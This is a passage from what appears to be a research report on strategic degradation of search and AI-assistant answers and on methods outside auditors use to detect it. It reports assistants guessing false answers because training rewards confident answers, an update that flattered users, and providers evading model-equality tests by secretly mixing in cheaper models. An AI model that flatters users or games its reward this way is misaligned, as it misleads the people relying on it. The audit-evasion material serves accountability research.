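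On a plan with full advertising, an extra unit of quality earns the provider m from advertisers, but the advertising reduces what that unit earns from subscriptions. When this loss exceeds m and the plan still carries some advertising, the provider supplies less quality than it would without advertising. In the example, this happens to users whose valuation of quality is between about 0.67 and 0.85. Below that range quality rises or stays at zero, and above it the plans carry no advertising.

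If a complete answer gave people less reason to click on ads, m would be negative and the provider would have a reason to hold back quality on plans that carry ads. White assumes, as do Burguet and colleagues, that a good organic result can take a sale away from an advertiser. Ji and colleagues assume the opposite, and acknowledge that the practices of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI make their assumption plausible but don't prove it.

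The model also implies that banning advertising is not always best for users. With one set of numbers, their total benefit is 0.049 when a rule caps advertising at 78 percent of the maximum, 0.042 under a ban and 0.032 with no limit. With other numbers, even a slight cap does harm, because advertising revenue pays for answers to people who would otherwise get none.

The model assumes that the provider has no competitors and always delivers the quality it promised for each plan. These assumptions limit how well it describes the real market. A company that can change its AI model without notice could sell a plan at one quality and later deliver another.

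### Summaries that keep readers from the source

An AI Overview can make information worse even when each sentence in it is reasonable. If the summary drops a warning or an exception, people who stop reading there won't see it, and the publisher loses visits that would have helped pay for the article. Google may have a motive, because publishers' advertisements compete with its own, as in the model by Burguet and colleagues.

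Google introduced AI Overviews deliberately and presents the summaries as a quicker way to an answer, which they are for many questions. But showing that they are strategic degradation would still require a comparison, by Google or anyone else, of what people learn with and without them, and proof that Google's staff knew the summaries left people worse informed. Publishers have sued over AI Overviews, but lost visits harm publishers whether or not readers get good answers.

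### Large differences in quality without a strategy

Leading assistants differ widely in how often they make things up, even when the companies have no evident reason to want false answers. Artificial Analysis tests AI models with factual questions and counts how often, when they fail to answer correctly, they give a false answer instead of saying they do not know. It published the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and those for the other three models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). As an illustration, the last column of the table shows how many false answers each model would give if it failed to answer 40 questions correctly.

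| Model | Share of such questions on which it guessed | False answers out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 |

The figures do not rank the models overall, because a model that guesses often may also answer more questions correctly. Cost-cutting does not explain them either, since Artificial Analysis ran the two models with the highest rates, GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5, at maximum effort, their most thorough setting. Training is a more likely cause, because if a company rewards its model for correct answers but not for saying it doesn't know, the model earns more reward by guessing. The rates for Google's two models differ almost threefold, so differences between companies' business models are not the whole explanation.

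These results show why a large gap between assistants is poor evidence of a motive, even when one gives 15 times as many false answers as another. Tolerating the guesses would be strategic only if staff knew of an affordable fix and rejected it because confident answers keep people coming back.

A case from April 2025 comes closer to that. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it agreed with them too readily. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, quote the company's later admission that it had not treated the problem as a "launch-blocking" safety concern. OpenAI had therefore given the problem little weight when it released the update, but it also withdrew the update, and it did not say in the admission that it wanted to keep people talking.

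Vecchione and colleagues also followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose assistants for emotional support. Participants described one-sided validation that distorted their perspective, and some kept using the assistants despite knowing the risks, often because other help was unavailable or too expensive. The group is too small to show how common this is, but the study suggests that an assistant can give worse advice without losing users, because people enjoy flattery.

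### What restrains the providers

Degrading answers is less attractive for an AI assistant with paying subscribers than it is in search. At the end of August, ChatGPT's advertising revenue came to roughly a dollar a year for each weekly user. One subscriber at $20 a month brings in as much as the advertising shown to about 240 average users, so OpenAI would be foolish to annoy many subscribers for the sake of advertisers. Advertising revenue per person is higher among those who see advertisements, and it is growing quickly.

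Subscriptions also remove the reward that Microsoft's Bing bug produced by accident. When a subscriber on a flat fee has to ask three times, the provider pays for the computing each time and earns nothing extra. On a plan with advertising, each further message may be another chance to show an advertisement. A company that offers both can therefore have less reason to answer well the first time for users who see advertising than for subscribers. Subscriptions do not remove the motive to save on computing, since a cheaper model raises the profit on every subscriber who doesn't notice the change.

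Competition between assistants helps when users can check the work. The people who complained about Claude Code were programmers, who can tell when a program fails and post examples that others can reproduce. Even so, Anthropic took five weeks to restore the old default. Someone asking about a tax rule or a backache can't test the answer this way and may not know that another assistant would have done better.

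Concern for its reputation can restrain a company even when users have no equally good alternative. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at Wharton, found that Fable 5 outperformed basically every other public model he had used, yet Anthropic dropped the hidden limits almost immediately. Goldman notes that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release, which may have made it more sensitive to criticism. But the critics were reacting to a paragraph Anthropic itself had published. Without it, they would have had to notice weaker answers to about one request in every 3,300.

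## Can outside audits detect worse information?

Anthropic's hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 would have affected about one request in 3,300. Someone who sent the model 1,000 ordinary requests would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of never encountering them. Outside audits of any platform can miss rare changes in the same way. A black-box auditor chooses what to type and reads what comes back, but cannot inspect the ranking code, the company's measurements or the pages it decided not to show. Such an audit can establish that information got worse, or that some people get worse information than others, but evidence of the reason usually has to come from elsewhere.

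### Scoring search results blind

The simplest way to audit a search engine is to run the same queries at intervals and pay people to judge the results. The raters must not know which company or date a page comes from, because people tend to favour familiar brands.

In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) compared the top five results from Google, Bing and Cliqz, a small German search engine that has since closed, for 493 queries that German users had typed in April 2020. Two research assistants and more than 560 people recruited online scored the results on a seven-point scale, with about four raters for each set. On average Google came first, Bing second and Cliqz a distant third, but the three scored about the same on popular queries. The gap came from rare queries, which made up 74 percent of searches in the data.

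The study also includes an experiment in deliberate degradation. At the researchers' request, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results from smaller and smaller shares of its data on past searches. On popular queries, a fifth of the data gave results as good as all of it. On rare queries, quality kept improving up to the full dataset. An auditor who sampled only popular queries would have found almost nothing wrong if Cliqz had discarded 80 percent of its data. Klein and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling from five bands of query popularity, with extra queries from the rarest band.

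Counting how many links have changed on a results page is cheaper than hiring raters, but a page can change a great deal without getting worse. Even on the most popular queries, Cliqz's top five results matched only about 65 percent of Google's, and raters liked both equally.

Blind scoring works best for relevance. Raters are less useful for accuracy because, like users, they may not know the right answer, and they also share users' tendency to overlook missing information unless they can compare the page with a fuller one. Klein and colleagues, like most such auditors, collected results that were not personalised, so their method would miss a change that depended on who was searching.

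### How many queries an audit needs

Suppose raters find 70 percent of a search engine's results relevant in spring, and an auditor wants to be able to catch a fall to 65 percent by autumn. By convention, the auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall, which statisticians call 80 percent power. If each query gets one verdict, relevant or not, the number of queries needed in each period is:

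- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.70 and 0.65. The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal distribution for the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. The result is 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 judged queries in each period. With four raters per query, as in the German study, the audit needs about 11,000 judgments across both periods.

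Small changes in the assumptions move that number a long way.

| What the auditor is trying to catch | Judged queries in each period |
|---|---|
| A fall from 70% to 65% across all queries | 1,370 |
| The same fall, when raters misjudge one query in ten | 2,250 |
| The same fall, when raters judge the same queries both times, and 10% get worse while 5% get better | 470 |
| A fall from 70% to 50%, confined to a tenth of queries | 8,400 |
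| That last fall, when the auditor samples only the affected tenth | 90 |

The fourth row shows how a company can hide a change by targeting it narrowly. If results get much worse for a tenth of queries and stay the same for the rest, the overall share falls only from 70 to 68 percent. An audit of 1,370 queries in each period would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting that drop. An auditor who already suspected hotel searches, for example, would need only 90 queries in each period. Outside audits are therefore much better at testing a specific complaint than at general monitoring.

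An average over all users understates harm concentrated in one group. Meta's system, for example, showed more scam advertisements to people who had already clicked on one. Auditors can test many groups separately, but then they have to correct for chance, because twenty tests at the 5 percent level produce one false alarm on average even if the company has done nothing.

### Accounts, donors and browser extensions

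Auditors can use automated accounts that imitate users to test whether a platform treats one kind of person worse than another. They give each account a profile, such as a place, an age or a history of clicks, and have all the accounts send the same queries at the same moment. Because platforms vary their pages at random, some accounts also need a twin with an identical profile to measure that variation. If twins differ in 6 percent of their results and accounts with different histories differ in 18 percent, roughly 12 percentage points come from the history. To study scam advertisements, an auditor could have one twin click on a suspicious advertisement and the other ignore it, then count the scam advertisements each sees over the following week.

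Audits that use scripted accounts isolate a cause well because the accounts differ in only one respect. They do not measure how many real people resemble the test profile, and a few days of scripted clicks are a poor substitute for years of use. Platforms also look for automated accounts and may block them or show them different results, as Google reportedly does with suspected rank trackers. Terms of service and laws on automated data collection also limit these audits.

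Volunteers can donate data by installing software that records the results and advertisements they see, or by downloading their own history and handing it over. This captures personalised pages that an automated account would never receive. With 1,000 donors, a change that reaches 1 percent of users, as Google's removal of European news did, would affect about ten of them, and ten people with hardly any European news in their results would stand out. A change that reaches one user in 1,000 would miss every donor 37 percent of the time. Donors also choose to take part, so they may differ from other users. A recording of what they saw also does not show the better page that the platform could have shown them.

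Researchers can use a browser extension to randomly vary what volunteers see and compare the effects. Allcott and colleagues used one to reverse the order of Bing's organic results. Such an experiment measures how much a change harms people and whether they notice it, which helps auditors judge whether a suspected change matters, but it can't show that the platform made the change.

Extensions could help with disputes such as the one over Google's European hotel listings. Researchers could show half the volunteers the September 2026 page and the other half the same page with live prices added back, then compare how many in each group find a room. They would have to get the prices from the hotels, since an extension can rearrange or delete what is on a page but cannot retrieve what the company has left out. Extensions also work mainly on computers, while much searching now happens on phones.

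### A date and a control country

When a platform is suspected of using information as leverage, auditors often have an obvious date to examine, such as the start of a negotiation or the passage of a law. They can compare results before and after that date, but search results change constantly for other reasons, such as worldwide ranking updates or a general decline of the web. Comparing with an unaffected country helps to remove these effects, since they occur in both places. Suppose the share of relevant results falls from 70 to 65 percent in Austria after a rule change, and from 70 to 68 percent in German-speaking Switzerland, where the rules stayed the same. If the two would otherwise have moved together, the rule change accounts for three of Austria's five lost percentage points.

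The comparison needs a large sample because both countries contribute random error. To detect a five-point fall in one country while the other stays at 70 percent, the auditor needs about 2,690 judged queries per country in each period. In total, that is nearly four times as many as the simple comparison requires.

Comparing an affected country with an unaffected one is most useful for detecting quiet changes, such as a gradual reduction in the traffic a platform sends to newspapers. Facebook's block on news in Canada was obvious without statistics. Auditors can sometimes compare websites instead of countries. X delayed links to some sites by five seconds but not links to others, so one person with a stopwatch could time both within a minute.

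The design has three main weaknesses. It requires measurements from before the date, which nobody can collect afterwards unless someone archived the pages. A company may also start changing its results early, or change them in the control country too, and either would shrink the measured effect. Finally, a decline after one date in one country may be a coincidence. Auditors can check for this by running the same comparison on dates when nothing happened. If gaps of three points appear often, the Austrian result is weak evidence. Even a convincing result would link the decline only to the date and not to a motive, because results can get worse after a new law whether the company is honestly complying or applying pressure.

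### Is the service running the model it advertises?

Auditors of AI models can test whether a company is running the model it sells, which is a narrower question than whether the model's answers are good. Several companies may sell API access to the same model, and some of them could save money by substituting a cheaper one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test for models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. Because answers vary from run to run, the auditor has to compare whole collections. The researchers took 25 short passages from Wikipedia and asked the model to continue each one. They collected about ten continuations per passage from the provider and ten from a genuine copy. For each pair of answers to the same passage, they counted how many positions held the same character. From the average counts they calculated:

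- distance = (match between two genuine answers) + (match between two of the provider's answers) − 2 × (match between one of each)

If two genuine answers match in 14 places on average, two of the provider's answers match in 14, and a genuine answer and a provider's answer match in 9, the distance is 14 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 10. If the provider runs the genuine model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. The last step is to calculate how large a distance chance alone would produce.

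In simulations that could compare the models' output word by word, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against alterations such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies and found that the output of 11 differed from that of the weights Meta had published. Each test cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every time, and some services' output differed from the genuine model's as much as an entirely different model's would. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that the companies did not see the results before publication.

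A model that differs from the genuine one is not necessarily worse. On a programming test, the distance from the genuine model was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. A provider may also have made its model differ by setting something up incorrectly. The method requires a genuine copy for comparison, as does the later method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025).

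#### Providers who try to avoid detection

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how well outside tests work against a provider that wants to cheat. Asking a model its name reveals little, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one. Programs trained to distinguish a model's writing from that of its quantized version did no better than chance. Standard exams also helped little, since one large Llama model scored 78.2 percent on a general knowledge test and its quantized version scored 77.8 percent.

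Mixing a quantized model with the original was an especially effective way to avoid detection. When a provider used the quantized model for only a fifth of requests, Model Equality Testing detected the change about 5 percent of the time, the same as its false alarm rate. Real faults can affect a similar share of requests. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Anthropic's technical problems in 2025 affected 16 percent of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

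Log probabilities, a model's numerical estimates of how likely each possible next word is, provide stronger evidence because they shift when someone alters the model even slightly. But many providers don't release them. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware, processors that can certify which program and model they are running. In their test, it slowed word output by less than 3 percent when 64 requests ran at once. The provider has to agree to install it, though, and Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to users reliably catches a provider determined to cheat.

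#### Cheaper tests and new targets

Later methods have made continuous monitoring affordable. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt to 189 services every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities of the first word of each reply. They found 37 likely changes. Monitoring one service hourly this way costs about 14 cents a year, against $146 with Model Equality Testing, but only 23 percent of the services they could reach on one large marketplace return log probabilities. A method from a 2026 study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the text of the reply. It looks for inputs for which the model rates two words almost equally likely, because a tiny change to the model then alters which word is more likely.

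Both methods can detect that a service has changed since monitoring began. They can't distinguish a switch to a cheaper model from a routine software update, and they miss any decline that happened before monitoring started.

Two 2026 papers deal with services that send some requests to a model other than the one they advertise. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* presents a method that looks for telltale answers from a second model. It works poorly when the advertised model has no distinctive style, such as GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* also estimates the share of requests sent to a substitute, in trials on 16 models.

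The clearest evidence of model substitution concerns unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 services that sell access to well-known models without the developers' permission, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. The researchers tested 24 model offerings from three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84 percent of the time through the official channel and about 37 percent through the resellers. The researchers say this evidence doesn't establish what the operators intended.

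Resellers can also serve the right model but reduce how much reasoning it does. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) test for this without a genuine copy of the model to compare against. The auditor sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the expensive reasoning setting and once at a cheap one. If the reseller secretly treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one.

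The auditor then bets on the expensive answer, starting with one unit of imaginary money. If the auditor stakes half the total each time, a win multiplies it by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, so eight wins in a row bring it to 25.6 units. If the reseller is cheating, the game is fair and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 percent. The auditor can therefore stop and certify the service as soon as the total passes 20. The published method spreads the money over many different stakes, but the logic is the same.

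The researchers could certify 20 of 27 models this way, with as few as 14 requests. Six of the seven commercial resellers they checked failed on at least one model. Some gave less reasoning than the customer requested, and others gave more, which raises the bill when a reseller charges by the word. A pass means only that the expensive setting received better treatment than the cheap one, so a reseller that sold the highest setting and delivered a middling one could still pass.

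Outside audits are weakest for the companies that matter most to ordinary users. An auditor can compare a reseller's service with the developer's own, but OpenAI and Anthropic develop the models they serve, and outsiders have no separate copy to compare them with. An auditor can show that such a company changed its service after a certain day, but not that the service could have been better from the start.

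### When the company recognises the auditor

All the methods so far assume that the company treats an auditor like any other user. Audit manipulation means treating auditors better than ordinary users, and a report about Meta suggests that it may take little effort.

Meta's Ad Library lets regulators and researchers search the advertisements on its platforms by keyword. In 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents about how Meta had dealt with Japanese regulators who were looking for scams. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the allegation that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches itself, and deleted the scam advertisements it found. This allegedly let Meta avoid a crackdown and the cost of verifying all its advertisers.

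No court has tested that account. It fits with other leaked documents on Meta's scam advertisements, but those documents are not independent confirmation, and Meta calls them selective. The conduct may also have an innocent explanation, since any company trying to reduce scams would search for the names of celebrities whom fraudsters often impersonate. Each deletion also protected users. But if Meta chose its search terms based on what regulators were typing, and not on where users were losing money, it was hiding scams from regulators more than it was reducing them.

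If 1,000 scam advertisements are running and regulators' usual searches would find 50 of them, deleting those 50 removes only 5 percent of the scams but makes it look as if there are none. Regulators could test for this by running half of their searches with terms they have never used before. If the new terms turn up far more scams than comparable old ones, someone has been deleting the advertisements that the usual searches would find. Advertisements recorded by volunteers would provide a second check, because they do not depend on the advertising library.

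Research partnerships with platforms have had related problems. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) reports that critics found Facebook's algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of political polarization in 2020. An earlier project was set back when the data Meta shared with researchers proved inconsistent. Neither problem shows that anyone meant to mislead, but both reduced what outsiders could learn.

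#### Questions the auditor can already answer

Most mathematical work on audit manipulation concerns fairness audits, which compare how often two groups get a yes from a system that makes yes-or-no decisions. Godinot and colleagues show that cheating on such an audit requires changing few answers. In an audit with 200 cases per group, changing two answers in one group can shrink the measured gap by one percentage point.

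An auditor who already knows some of the right answers can catch altered ones. In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' method, the auditor collects cases with known answers from independent sources, submits them to the company, and counts the errors. Honest systems also make mistakes, so the auditor sets an error threshold based on how well the best available systems do. A company that changes its answers to look fair will make more errors and may exceed the threshold.

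The researchers prove that a company which knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest, so the auditor's known answers must stay secret. Even when they were secret, companies in the experiments could typically hide an unfair gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. In one task, judging whether a person in a photograph was smiling, the gap a company could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor asked more questions, up to 5,000. This task was easier than the others, so honest systems made fewer errors and the auditor could set a stricter threshold. In the other three set-ups, some unfairness stayed hidden however many questions the auditor asked.

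For search engines and AI assistants, the equivalent of the smiling photographs would be queries with one undisputed answer, such as queries for a tax office's official website or a hospital's phone number. "Best hotel in Lisbon" is a much poorer check because people can reasonably disagree about the answer.

#### The arithmetic of check questions

Godinot and colleagues give a formula for the chance of catching a company that alters its answers for an audit:

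- chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

The audit contains n questions, and the company alters its answers to m of them. Hidden among them are k check questions whose ordinary answers the auditor already knows, for example because people asked them earlier through the public service. With probability q, the company can't tell a check question from the others, so it is as likely to alter that answer as any other.

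Suppose there are 30 check questions and the company alters a tenth of its answers. If it never recognises a check question, q is 1 and the chance of detection is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent. If it recognises half of them, q is 0.5 and the chance is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79 percent. Check questions therefore remain useful even when the company recognises many of them.

Outside audits are much worse at detecting small alterations than large ones. In the audit of 400 cases where two altered answers are enough, 30 perfect check questions have only a 14 percent chance of catching an altered answer. Reaching 95 percent would take about 600 check questions, more than the audit's 400 cases.

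The formula also assumes that an honest company always gives the known answer. But search engines update their results and AI assistants word their replies partly at random, so even honest services sometimes give a different answer. If an honest service departs from the known answer 2 percent of the time, 30 check questions will produce at least one mismatch in about 45 percent of audits. The auditor therefore has to compare the rate of mismatches with the rate expected from an honest service and can't treat a single mismatch as proof.

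#### Hiding the test from the company

Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious audit" to make manipulation harder by hiding which answers the auditor checks. The auditor and the company first agree on a large pool of questions. The company answers all of them and gives the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its answers, so it cannot change them later. The auditor then picks a random part of the pool and retrieves those answers through private information retrieval, a technique that lets someone fetch a record from a database without the owner learning which one. Fetching a record from an eight-gigabyte database took under four seconds.

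A company that wants to cheat now has to alter answers throughout the pool, because any of them might count. The researchers calculated the effect for several public datasets, assuming that audits used half of the pool and that the company wanted to hide half of its unfairness.

| Data, and the groups compared | Answers altered, ordinary audit | Answers altered, oblivious audit | Chance of detection with 50 check questions, ordinary → oblivious |
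|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% → 90% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% → 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% → 2.8% |

The company has to alter four times as many answers in a pool twice as large, so the altered share doubles and detection becomes more likely. The last row shows the limit of this effect. There, the smaller language group made up only 8 percent of the data and there was little unfairness to hide, so altering a few answers was still enough to hide it.

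The audit has two other limits when applied to information services. The company knows the whole pool, so it could behave well on everything in it and badly elsewhere. The pool must therefore resemble what people ask, including the rare queries that together make up most searches. The company also has to take part, so an independent researcher could not run the audit alone, and in practice a regulator must be able to require it.

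#### Scores that a platform cannot game

Regulators may prefer to judge a platform by a single number, such as the average harmfulness of the posts it recommends to children. A platform can improve this number without making anyone safer. If a content classifier gives two versions of the same harmful post different scores, the platform can recommend the version with the lower score.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, propose a remedy. The auditor publishes a list of which versions count as the same content, and gives every version the highest score that any version in its group has received. Switching between versions then gains the platform nothing. The audit can also certify a ceiling on the real harm:

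- share of recommendations that are harmful ≤ (measured score / α) + η

To find α, the auditor takes the highest score in each harmful group and picks the lowest of these. This value measures how well the classifier recognises the harmful content that is hardest for it to detect. The other term, η, allows for mistakes in sorting and labelling the content.

In a hypothetical catalogue of ten items, where α is 0.85 and there are no labelling mistakes, a platform with a measured score of 0.20 can have at most 0.20 / 0.85, or about 24 percent, harmful recommendations. Burnat and Davidson also calculated what a platform would recommend if it maximized engagement within the rules. With ordinary scoring and a limit of 0.10, it could recommend only harmful posts and still pass. With the new scoring, it recommended no harmful posts at the same limit, and at a limit of 0.20 harmful posts made up 7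 percent of its recommendations.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the classifier and the groups. If the classifier gives every version of some harmful post a score of 0.05 or less, α is at most 0.05 and the ceiling at a measured score of 0.20 is 400 percent, which rules out nothing. The auditor also has to check the label on each version separately, because a platform could concentrate its recommendations on the few the auditor mislabeled. The method doesn't cover new versions outside the published rules, or a platform that lobbies to change those rules. Burnat and Davidson tested it only on synthetic data. The method should also work for misleading health claims or fraudulent advertisements, which are just as easy to reword, provided that auditors can agree on which versions make the same claim.

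## What would show that the degradation was intended?

An outside auditor can measure a fall in quality, but the reason for it is usually in the company's own files, if anyone wrote it down. Five questions help distinguish strategic degradation from declines with innocent causes. Each is generally harder to answer than the last.

1. Did quality fall, or stay lower than it could have been?
2. Did people at the company know?
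3. Was a better version available at similar cost?
4. Did the company gain, and does the timing fit?
5. Can bugs, costs, spam or legal duties explain it instead?

A company can knowingly release a worse version of its product, earn more from it and still have an innocent reason. It can also have several reasons at once. Facebook's managers in Australia, for example, may have both feared breaking the new law and welcomed the disruption.

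The table applies the questions to four cases. "Found" means that a court ruled on the point. "Admitted" means that the company or its executives accept it. "Alleged" means that the answer relies on critics, whistleblowers or leaked documents whose meaning the company disputes. "Company's account" marks an explanation that nobody outside the company has confirmed.

| | Google's 2019 revenue push | Facebook in Australia, 2021 | Meta's scam advertisements | Google's European layout, 2026 |
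|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did quality fall? | No evidence of worse organic results | Yes, health and emergency pages vanished (admitted) | Yes, 15 billion high-risk scam advertisements a day (alleged) | Yes, by Google's own measurements (admitted) |
| Did the company know? | Head of search knew worse results would add queries (admitted) | Staff reported the wrongly blocked pages (alleged) | Staff measured the fraud (alleged) | Yes (admitted) |
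| Better version at similar cost? | Does not arise without a worse one | Yes, staff could unblock pages by hand (alleged) | Yes for 800 known accounts, arguable for verifying everyone (alleged) | Unknown, because nobody has settled whether live prices were lawful |
| Gain and timing? | Such pushes put launches that raised advertising prices first (found) | Government agreed to soften the law six days later; the block caused it (alleged) | About $7 billion a year (alleged) | An argument against the DMA (alleged); effect on revenue unknown |
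| Another explanation? | Managers raised prices instead | Faulty exemption lists and legal caution (company's account) | Risk of banning honest firms, focus on worse harms (company's account) | A duty to stop self-preferencing (found by the Commission, not a court) |

Only one answer in the table comes from a court, and it concerns the prices advertisers paid. The cases also lack different pieces of evidence. The 2019 Google case lacks a document approving a change that lowered the IS score. The Facebook case lacks a message explaining why managers waited to fix pages they knew about. The European layout case lacks any test of a page that kept live prices.

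### Which records hold the answers

Quality scores such as the IS score can show that results got worse. Experiment results can show what the company could have offered instead, because an experiment gives different versions to similar users at the same time. Launch approvals identify the people who saw the results before the change launched. Messages between teams often contain the reasons for the change, including ones nobody would put in a formal approval.

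Suppose a company tests two layouts for a month. Layout A scores 62 for quality and earns $1.00 per user, while layout B scores 61 and earns $1.03. They cost the same to run, and a manager who has seen all these figures approves B. The records show that the manager knowingly chose the lower-scoring layout, which earned more, when the company could have afforded the other. They don't show whether B had some advantage that the score missed, such as loading faster on old phones, so an investigator would have to read what the manager and the engineers wrote to each other.

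When a company keeps its quality and revenue records separate, it may have no employee who knew that quality had fallen and revenue had risen. Google's firewall, for example, kept Ryan Moulton from learning how his 2020 experiments affected advertising revenue. An investigator then has to combine the two sets of records and find out who could see both.

Internal messages are the easiest evidence to misread, because people exaggerate, joke and, like Ben Gomes in 2019, describe bad ideas in order to object to them. A single message also shows only what one person thought. It is stronger evidence of intent when the company then did what the message proposed, with the approval of people who could have stopped it.

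### Why lawsuits and leaks have supplied most of the evidence

Companies choose which internal tests to publish, and journalists cannot compel them to release the rest. But through discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, and some of those documents become public as exhibits.

Internal evidence of intent can take years to become public. On 23 March 2019, Gomes emailed two colleagues about the advertising side's code yellow. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]*, a list of trial exhibits, shows that the department posted the email on 2 November 2023, more than four and a half years later. The list also includes a Google document from January 2018 called "Randomization we can explain to advertisers". Because Google introduced a randomised auction the next year, the title may suggest an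 intent to mislead advertisers, but it could equally describe an honest wish to be understood. Only the full document can settle which reading is right.

Discovery also recovers only what a company kept. For years Google deleted many employee chats after 24 hours unless the employee chose to save them, even while it had a duty to preserve evidence. Judge Mehta imposed no penalty for this, but wrote that he was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". The deletions don't prove that the chats were incriminating, but they make the absence of an incriminating order in the Google record weaker evidence of innocence.

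Whistleblowers can reveal evidence sooner than lawsuits do, and on matters over which nobody has sued. The Facebook documents came out 15 months after the block in Australia. According to Popovich, they show staff flagging wrongly blocked pages in the internal tool that Facebook uses to track problems and their solutions. Entries in such a tool are better evidence than recollection because they can establish when people knew of a problem. The whistleblowers also said that everyone who worked on the project understood it as a negotiating tactic, which is harder to check. Employees who leak documents also choose which ones to take.

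Legal channels for whistleblowers fit this subject poorly, because making information worse is seldom an offence in itself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of large penalties, but only for breaches of securities law, so an employee would have to argue that the company had misled investors. The criminal conspiracy alleged in the Facebook case would be much harder to prove than a deliberate delay. In April 2024 the European Commission launched a more suitable channel, a set of online tools that let insiders anonymously report breaches of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

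### What the Digital Services Act can reveal

The Digital Services Act could produce some of this evidence without a lawsuit or a leak. It puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

#### Recommender systems

Article 27 concerns recommender systems, which select what to suggest to each user. The text published by the Council of the EU requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions the most significant criteria these systems use and why some criteria matter more than others. The article does not cover search engines.

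The Digital Services Act's transparency duty is too general to expose degradation. If a company says its feed ranks posts by "your interests, recency and popularity", that description still fits after someone at the company lowers the ranking of links to newspapers. In *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act*, Budzinski and Karg (2022) warned that these systems could distort competition and spread ideological bias, and concluded that the Act's transparency approach would not prevent the possible harms. A false description could still become evidence of intent, since a company that conceals a criterion probably knows that users would object to it.

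In an early ruling in October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users back to a feed based on profiling after they had chosen another one. The order protects users' choice of feed, but it does not establish whether either feed is worse than Meta could make it.

#### Yearly audits

Article 37 provides much better access to the evidence. Once a year, each of the largest companies must pay an independent firm to audit it and must give that firm access to all relevant data and premises, which would include quality scores, approvals and experiment results. The firm's fee may not depend on the result.

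In the first round of audits, published in 2024, auditors used that access mainly to check whether companies had documented their risk assessments and linked each risk to a stated remedy, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). X was the only company to receive a negative opinion on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms such as threats to elections or media freedom. In four other cases the auditors declined to give an opinion because the Commission was already investigating, so outsiders learn least from the audits in the cases where suspicion is strongest.

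KPMG (2026), an accounting firm with an interest in the market for audits, found that positive audit opinions across platforms rose from 72 percent in the first round to 79 percent in the second, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 percent. Platforms may have improved their conduct, or they may only have documented it better.

In Google's second audit, the accounting firm EY found that Google's services had met 331 obligations, or 94 percent of those it audited, which leaves about 21 unmet. Every service still received a negative overall opinion, because the rules require one if the company fails on a single obligation. Google (2025) objected that a failure might concern only how it documents its compliance. That criticism is fair, and it means that readers cannot tell from the overall opinion whether Google harmed its users or only documented its compliance poorly.

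The 2026 reports have the same limit. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that the documents do not address whether companies are keeping users safe. Auditors do sometimes challenge a company's reasoning. FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's argument against checking every visitor's age and, for the second year in a row, rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors. An auditor could question a ranking change in the same way, but none of the duties that auditors check under the Act requires a search company to show the best results it can.

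#### Data for regulators and researchers

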